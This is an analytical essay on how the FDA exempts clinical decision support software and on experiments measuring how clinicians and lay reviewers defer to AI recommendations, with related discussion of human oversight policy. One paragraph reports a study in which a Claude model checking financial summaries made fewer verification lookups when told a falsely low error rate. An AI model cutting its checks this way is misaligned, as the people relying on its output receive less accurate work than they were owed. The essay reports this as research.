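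In a third example, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device because the doctor can't see which data it took from the patient's record, how the training cases were spread across sites and types of patient, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

For the exempt chemotherapy program, the FDA assumes that the doctor will have "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. If the program cites six studies and each takes 15 minutes to assess, she needs 90 minutes for one patient. The developer can supply the studies, but the hospital decides how much time she has to assess them.

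The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. This is more realistic than OpenAI's usage policies, which require human review but don't address how long it takes. But the FDA's examples of urgency all concern the patient's condition, such as a stroke or a heart attack. The guidance doesn't disqualify software because of a doctor's workload, though a doctor with a full waiting room may have as little time to read as one treating an emergency.

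### What the FDA relaxed in January 2026

Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a program that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment failed the third condition, because the agency thought it directed the professional's judgement instead of supporting it. The FDA reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. A list of options, even a ranked one, was acceptable. The FDA also counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output, so software that returned such a score remained a device.

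The agency replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. A specific output still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules. Its examples include software that predicts the risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

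The FDA also dropped the passage about single answers and automation bias, and did not explain why in the new guidance. The omission matters because someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate, and in practice the developer will usually decide first. If the developer is wrong, the doctor sees one drug and has no list to remind her of the alternatives.

The FDA also loosened what it asks developers to disclose about the software's logic. In 2022 it asked them to summarise the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations. It now asks for the "general approach", in as much detail as suits the user, and tells developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant facts first. This may well help busy doctors, who are more likely to read a short explanation than a long one, but it also gives developers more control over what doctors see.

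The FDA changed little on urgency. Two of its officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third condition but still does under the fourth. Software must meet all four conditions to be exempt, so the change does not help developers whose products support urgent decisions.

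Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the changes "more than minor" and find it unusual that the FDA made them without seeking public comment. Their view seems more accurate for a company whose software gives a single recommendation. Even so, that company has gained only a promise about enforcement. Its software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy.

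### A sepsis alert and an antibiotic recommendation

Suppose a hospital installs software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software takes a patient's temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results from her record and sounds an alarm if they suggest sepsis.

A sepsis alarm can meet the first condition if it uses finished laboratory results and occasional routine measurements. It fails that condition if it analyses hourly heart-rate readings, because the FDA treats them as a pattern. It meets the second condition because ordinary test results count as medical information. It fails the third because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. The FDA therefore lists a sepsis alarm as a device. The FDA's leniency toward software that gives a single answer doesn't apply here, because it covers only software that meets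 the fourth condition.

This result is sensible because a nurse who hears the alarm can't stop to read a validation study, so someone should examine the software before the hospital uses it. She also can't review the basis for an alarm that never sounds. The FDA counts failing to act because no prompt appeared as a form of automation bias, and disclosing the reasons for recommendations does nothing to prevent it.

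One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Under the 2022 guidance, it would have failed the third condition because it recommends a specific treatment. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against it, provided that only one option is appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA still oversees it.

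The doctor can check this recommendation against the patient's history and a treatment guideline. She probably has time to do this for a mild infection in a clinic, but with a sepsis patient on a ward at night, she has no more time than the nurse had. A developer that labels the program for routine prescribing could still benefit from the FDA's leniency even if doctors often use it in emergencies.

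### Whether clinicians check when they can

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

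*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

Software that analyses mammograms can't qualify for the exemption, because it processes medical images. But the experiment tests the exemption's assumption that a trained professional who can examine the evidence will use her own judgement. These radiologists had the image in front of them, and most still did badly when the suggestion was wrong.

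Both sets of figures come from readings with a suggestion on the screen, so the results don't show that the suggestions did more harm than good. Suppose inexperienced readers would rate 70% of mammograms correctly on their own. A right suggestion would then raise their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and a wrong one would lower it by 50. They would do better with the software as long as fewer than about 16% of its suggestions were wrong. If 5% were wrong, they would rate about 77% of mammograms correctly. Patients could benefit on average from doctors who defer to the software, but only if it is accurate, and the FDA has not checked the accuracy of exempt software.

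*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison, with nine readers looking at 20 brain scans both with and without AI. In some scans the software marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience protected readers much better here than in the mammography experiment, but the nine readers were divided into three groups, so one or two unusually careful people could account for the difference.

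Telling clinicians about a system's weaknesses may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for ultrasound staff, describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. If that also happens in ordinary practice, disclosing a system's limits, as the FDA wants developers to do, will prevent fewer errors than the agency hopes.

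A clinician may change her mind after seeing an AI output without deferring to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* records why radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty, revised their work after seeing AI results. Some changed a rating because the software had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When residents changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the software. A resident who looks at the image again is doing what the exemption requires, but one who only feels surer has no new evidence from the image.

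### Whether a language model's reasons are a basis

A language model can write a reason for any recommendation, which seems to make the fourth condition easy to meet. Suppose it recommends a lower dose of a drug because the patient's kidneys are working poorly, and it cites a guideline. The doctor can look up the kidney test and read the guideline. If the test is normal or the guideline recommends the usual dose, the doctor has caught the mistake. This check works whether or not the stated reason describes how the model arrived at the dose.

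The doctor has more trouble checking for what the model left out. If it missed an allergy, its recommendation can be dangerous even if every reason it gives is true. To find the omission, she has to read the patient's record, which the software was supposed to save her from doing.

The FDA also wants professionals to know which data the software used and how its logic applied to the patient. A language model's explanation of this is also an output and may be wrong. The developer can partly solve the problem with ordinary software that logs which test results and notes the model received and lists them beside the recommendation. A doctor could see from the list that the patient's allergy record never reached the model, but not whether the model failed to use a record it did receive.

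Developers often can't explain the model. Many generative products use another company's general-purpose model and come with little information about its training data or design, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Similar questions can produce different answers, and invented statements can look credible. Developers may also change the model or its instructions after testing, so a study may not describe the version a doctor later uses.

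A doctor can therefore use the stated reasons to review an output when those reasons point to something outside the model, such as a laboratory result or a published guideline. If they only describe how the model reached its output, the doctor has nothing to compare them with.

Fluent explanations might even make deference worse, because they can sound more certain than the evidence justifies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, calls this concern plausible but found no studies that tested it directly. A test would need to compare how often people make mistakes with the model's help and without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the model's wrong suggestion, but some residents might make the same mistake without help.

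### Light rules and the gap between label and use

Industry groups argue that the FDA went further in 2022 than Congress allowed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the agency had held back useful software by adding conditions without a clear basis in the statute. The critics have a point about software that gives a single answer, because the statute refers to "recommendations" and does not require a list of options. Their case is weaker for urgent decisions, since a doctor with no time can't independently review a recommendation.

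The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules, whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Delay can hurt patients. The FDA's list of exempt examples includes software that warns of dangerous drug combinations, and a pharmacist can check such a warning against the drug's official label. If the developer had to wait a year for clearance, some patients would suffer reactions that the warning could have prevented.

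The main objection to light rules is that a label stating the intended use does not control how doctors use the software. A developer writes the label before any hospital installs the software. The hospital then sets the workload, and a doctor under pressure may treat a suggestion as an instruction. Several of the FDA's lenient examples depend on such wording, such as a treatment plan that a professional should review, revise and finalise. naviHealth also called its predicted discharge dates "estimates only".

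The FDA raised related doubts about generative AI in a discussion paper of August 2026. It noted that open-ended products make it harder to confine intended use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It also asked whether telling patients to "talk to your doctor" makes an output any less directive. The same question arises when a product tells doctors to use their own judgement.

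The law lets the health secretary return exempt software to FDA oversight, after notice and public comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But someone first has to notice a pattern of harm, which can be hard because when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug on the software's advice, the patient's record may show only the doctor's decision.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and other providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Prudent AI's contract does the opposite, making the lender responsible for validating outputs. The providers are right about errors that only show up across many patients. A doctor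 who sees 20 recommendations a week can't tell whether the software is wrong 2% or 4% of the time, but a developer with 100,000 records can. But the doctor is better placed to notice that a patient mentioned an allergy that morning.

No medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way in September 2026, according to MedTech Dive. Two products that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists have an FDA designation meant to speed up development and review, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Both analyse images, so they can't use the exemption, no matter how carefully radiologists check the drafts.

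Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA's discussion paper drew hundreds of comments. In the discussion paper, the FDA considers evaluating generative products somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards evaluate doctors, with standard tests followed by evidence from clinical settings. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists several ways to gather that evidence, including shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside normal care. If staff never see its answers, shadow deployment can measure how often the software is wrong but not how often doctors would follow its wrong answers. To measure that, the FDA would need studies in which clinicians see the outputs, including wrong ones, under their normal workload.

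## Experiments on designs meant to reduce deference

Outside medicine, researchers have often tested how people respond to wrong outputs. They usually recruit members of the public online, give them a short task and a simulated AI, and make some of its suggestions wrong. Then they vary the screen's design and count how often people still follow the wrong suggestions. These experiments can isolate the effect of a design, which lawsuits can't, but the participants have little to lose.

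### Deciding first, or asking to see the output

A reviewer who has already worked out her own answer should notice an AI's wrong answer more easily. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

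In some versions, the AI's suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. Three other versions slowed people down by making them answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another version had no AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. The slower designs cut this to 48% and raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI got 49% of the same pictures right, so the slower designs reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong suggestions.

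Across all the pictures, the slower designs were barely more accurate than showing the suggestion at once. People named the right ingredient 57% of the time with the slower designs, 56% when the suggestion appeared at once and 42% without AI. If the slower designs helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, they must have hurt when it was right. These averages imply that, when the AI was right, people using the slower designs answered correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. On those rough figures, slowing people down improves accuracy only if more than about a fifth of suggestions are wrong. A lender whose income tool errs in 2% of files could make more mistakes with a slower design, although the five-point gap may be due to chance.

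The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another. So a lender can't conclude from this experiment that making underwriters calculate every income first works better than hiding the tool's figure behind a button, which takes far less time.

Participants rated the slower designs as more complex than the others (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked the slower designs slightly less, though not significantly so. People who trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an employer that chose a design by surveying its staff could easily choose a bad one.

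*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) still describes deciding first as the best-studied structural remedy and cites this 2021 experiment. Comparable tests with current language models are hard to find. The method also suits a number or a yes-or-no answer much better than a ten-page draft, because a reviewer would have to write her own draft before reading the model's.

### Explanations and confidence figures

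Explanations are meant to help reviewers find errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. If the income tool highlights three payments it treated as transfers, the underwriter can look up three invoice numbers. If it reports only that "cash-flow stability" lowered the result, she has to redo the calculation to find the mistake.

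Explanations can also make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment on language-model answers in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about fairness on 48 people making simulated parole decisions. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a high agreement rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove deference. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies this weakness in the usual way of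 measuring reliance.

The evidence on confidence figures is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which a confidence score brought people's trust more in line with the model's reliability. But when Buçinca and colleagues added a confidence figure to the less certain suggestions, it made no significant difference. Wording may matter too, since earlier work cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people rely less on a language model's answer when it includes first-person expressions of doubt. This helps only if those expressions appear mainly in wrong answers.

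### Warnings and disclaimers

A permanent on-screen disclaimer is easy to add, and it is the design closest to a sole-basis clause. The best available test is *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), in which 400 people took advice from a language model while answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, or estimating quantities from pictures. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that implied an answer without stating it.

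On the logic questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. The other two designs made people reject more bad advice, but they also seemed to make them reject more good advice. On the picture task, none of the three designs improved appropriate reliance.

Similarly, hiding the word "decline" from an underwriter could make her rely less on the tool without making her any better at spotting its errors.

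The disclaimer's success is encouraging, but these participants saw it in one short session, while an underwriter might see the same sentence on forty files a day. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate paragraphs with disclaimers in different positions and found that position had no significant effect. But people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.1 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so these ratings are weak evidence about warnings.

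### Written reasons

Good experiments on requiring written reasons are hard to find. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) lists written justification for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

The nearest evidence is a randomised experiment, described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. This supports the worry about demanding a reason only from reviewers who disagree, but it doesn't show whether demanding one for every decision would help. To find out, researchers would need to compare reviewers who give no reasons, those who give them only for overrides and those who always give them.

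### Seeding known errors

An employer could add AI outputs it knows are wrong to reviewers' queues and count how many each reviewer catches. Laboratory researchers routinely do this to measure deference, but studies that test it as a safeguard in real workplaces are hard to find.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test of a Claude model that checked financial summaries against company filings. When told the error rate was 3% although it was really 30%, the model made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Nine lookups were enough to check every line. The result isn't evidence about people, but it suggests how seeding, or deliberately planting errors, might help. Staff who know their employer does this should expect more errors and may therefore check more.

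Seeding review queues with deliberately wrong recommendations would at least distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, which override rates can't do. If a lender plants 20 wrong recommendations in each queue, and one underwriter catches 18 while another catches 4, the first probably read the files more carefully. The lender would have to remove the planted recommendations before sending any letters to applicants.

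### The University of Washington hiring experiment

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied people who chose job candidates with help from a racially biased AI. The 528 participants, recruited online in the US, considered applicants for 16 occupations, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two applicants were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers matched these four men for quality and signalled their race through names and membership of student and heritage organisations. The fifth applicant was unqualified, and anyone who chose him failed an attention check.

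Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three rounds they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For moderate bias, the researchers copied how often three real language models favoured white applicants, or applied the same bias in favour of the other applicants. Under severe bias, the AI recommended only the white applicants or only the others.

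Without AI, participants picked a white majority for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white applicants. Under moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendation rates.

Even people who called the AI's recommendations poor or unimportant changed their choices under some kinds of bias, and hiring experience made no clear difference. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with social status. They chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

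The four main applicants were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI in any one round. It was a reasonable way to break a tie, especially with a minute per résumé. The harm appears only over many decisions, when equally good applicants of one race keep losing. A recruiter filling three vacancies couldn't see that pattern, and she could truthfully say she had read every résumé and picked only qualified people. A sole-basis clause would do little to prevent this harm, and the employer would have to compare outcomes across recruiters to detect it.

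The experiment is less informative about how people treat a recommendation that the file contradicts. The AI never recommended the unqualified applicant, so participants had no obvious mistake to catch. They still chose him in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%, which suggests that many were rushing. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds and others affected by an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526.

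### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people phone a hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, and a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced software that uses government records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. If a child's risk of removal from the home scored 18 or more, the software marked the investigation as mandatory. The screener could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

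A fault made some database searches return zeros, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors in an experiment on real families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done.

When a case was marked mandatory, screeners sent it for investigation 66% of the time, and 57% of the time when the mark was a mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the score should have been higher, and around 30% otherwise.

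Social workers then visited these families and accepted more than half of those whose displayed score was too low for services, compared with 15% of the others. The screeners had evidently noticed real signs of risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

Their resistance was only partial, since they still sent 57 of every 100 wrongly marked families for investigation. How many they would have sent without the mark is unknown, but they sent about 45% of all cases, so some deference is likely. Many of the scoring errors were also small.

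Unlike most laboratory participants, the screeners had all four parts of meaningful review, which are information, time, competence and authority. They had heard the caller and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct family history, and they had time to read it. They had learned the job before the software arrived, so they knew how to judge a family without a score. They could also disagree, though in a mandatory case this required a supervisor's signature. Wilson's participants had four minutes and no information they could use to detect a bad recommendation.

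De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these conditions mattered most, because every screener had all of them. They also don't know whether explanations would have helped. Screeners given a list of the inputs might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have decided they didn't need to open the records.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also suggests that laboratory results overstate deference among staff. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias, and the four that didn't all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Experts can still defer to wrong outputs, though, as the radiologists did with the mammogram ratings.

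### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions based solely on automation, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. He argues that most research finds people unable to do what these rules expect, because they follow wrong outputs, override right ones, and often do no better with explanations or training.

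He then argues that such rules make things worse by legitimising flawed tools. A government that would never let an unreliable tool decide alone can adopt it by promising that an official will check it. If the tool fails, the official gets the blame, although her superiors chose the tool and a vendor built it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the police chief and the companies behind the face-matching system blamed the investigators. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it only a "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations.

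Green also finds a contradiction in the Loomis ruling. If a risk score may not change a sentence, judges have no reason to look at it, but it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. This objection is strong against the claim that Loomis would have received the same sentence anyway, but weaker against sole-basis clauses in general, because a score can change the outcome of a close case without being the only reason for the decision.

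Green would make the agency justify the tool in writing before using it, instead of relying on the individual reviewer. The agency would have to provide evidence that the tool is suitable and that staff can oversee it, and the public would review the justification before approval.

One reply to Green is that oversight can work if staff work under the same conditions as the Allegheny screeners. Green cites the Allegheny study as counterevidence and accepts that deciding before seeing the AI output can improve results. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because anyone who thinks oversight works under the right conditions should also want an agency to prove that its reviewers have those conditions. A county could do this by testing its own screeners on old cases with altered scores.

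The reply answers only part of Green's argument. He also points out that even perfect review can't fix a tool with an unjust purpose. If he is right that police shouldn't use facial recognition at all, detectives who check every match carefully only make its use easier to defend.

Another objection, harder for supporters of sole-basis clauses to answer, is that if the tool is better than the reviewer, making her rely on it less could produce more wrong decisions. Green himself accepts that too much human involvement can lower the quality of decisions that need little discretion when the tool is trustworthy.

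### When a person with AI does worse than AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was a Hedges' *g* of −0.23, which is the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

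Most of those systems were older and non-generative. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size (*g*) of 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by a *g* of 0.35.

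Both results can be true of the same underwriter. Suppose she would get 750 of 1,000 files right on her own and the tool gets 900 right. When she reviews the tool's recommendations, she corrects 40 of its 100 errors but changes 80 right answers to wrong ones. The result is 860 right answers, 110 more than she would get alone but 40 fewer than if the lender had used every recommendation without review. A rule that made her override more often would help only if she also got better at choosing what to override.

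This is fairly good evidence that requiring independence from the tool can reduce accuracy. But results varied widely between experiments, and the few that measured AI alone may not be typical. The 2026 analysis also relied on AI agents that could misread a paper, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

In ordinary work, the reviewer may have information that the tool lacks. An underwriter can phone an electrician about invoice numbers, and a call screener hears the caller's voice. A laboratory task in which the person and the tool see the same picture leaves out this advantage. Improving average accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. If the tool's errors fall mostly on self-employed applicants, a lender may have to correct them even if doing so causes a few extra mistakes elsewhere.

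Dividing the work may be better than asking one person to check everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain the improvement. In the electrician's case, the software could add up the deposits and the underwriter could decide which were transfers.

### Workload, targets, blame and months of use

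Wilson and colleagues gave every participant four minutes, so their experiment can't show whether people would have resisted the biased recommendations with ten. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review in which people skipped checks more often when they had a lot to think about. Research on time pressure itself is inconsistent, according to the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). To learn how well a design works when the caseload doubles, researchers would have to vary the caseload as well as the design.

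Experiments also tend to reward accuracy or pay a flat fee. Buçinca and colleagues gave a $3 bonus to the best performer in each batch, whereas naviHealth reportedly judged staff by how closely patients' stays matched its predictions. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less when checking its output is more worthwhile. Penalizing staff for disagreeing with the AI should increase over-reliance, but none of these experiments did so.

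Blaming people for errors could make them defer to a tool less or more. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable reduced automation bias. But an official who gets more blame for an error after overriding the tool than after following it has a reason to follow it, as Kentucky's judges may have had. An experiment could separate these effects by penalising one group for every error and another only for errors made after an override.

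The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the hiring experiment about 25, too short to show whether people get used to a warning, find a quick way past a form or lose the skill to work without the tool. The Allegheny data cover nearly a year and a half after the county began using the software, but the screeners had learned their job without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who started later would do as well. The county could find out by giving earlier and later hires the same old cases, some with altered scores, and comparing how many of the wrong scores each group rejects.
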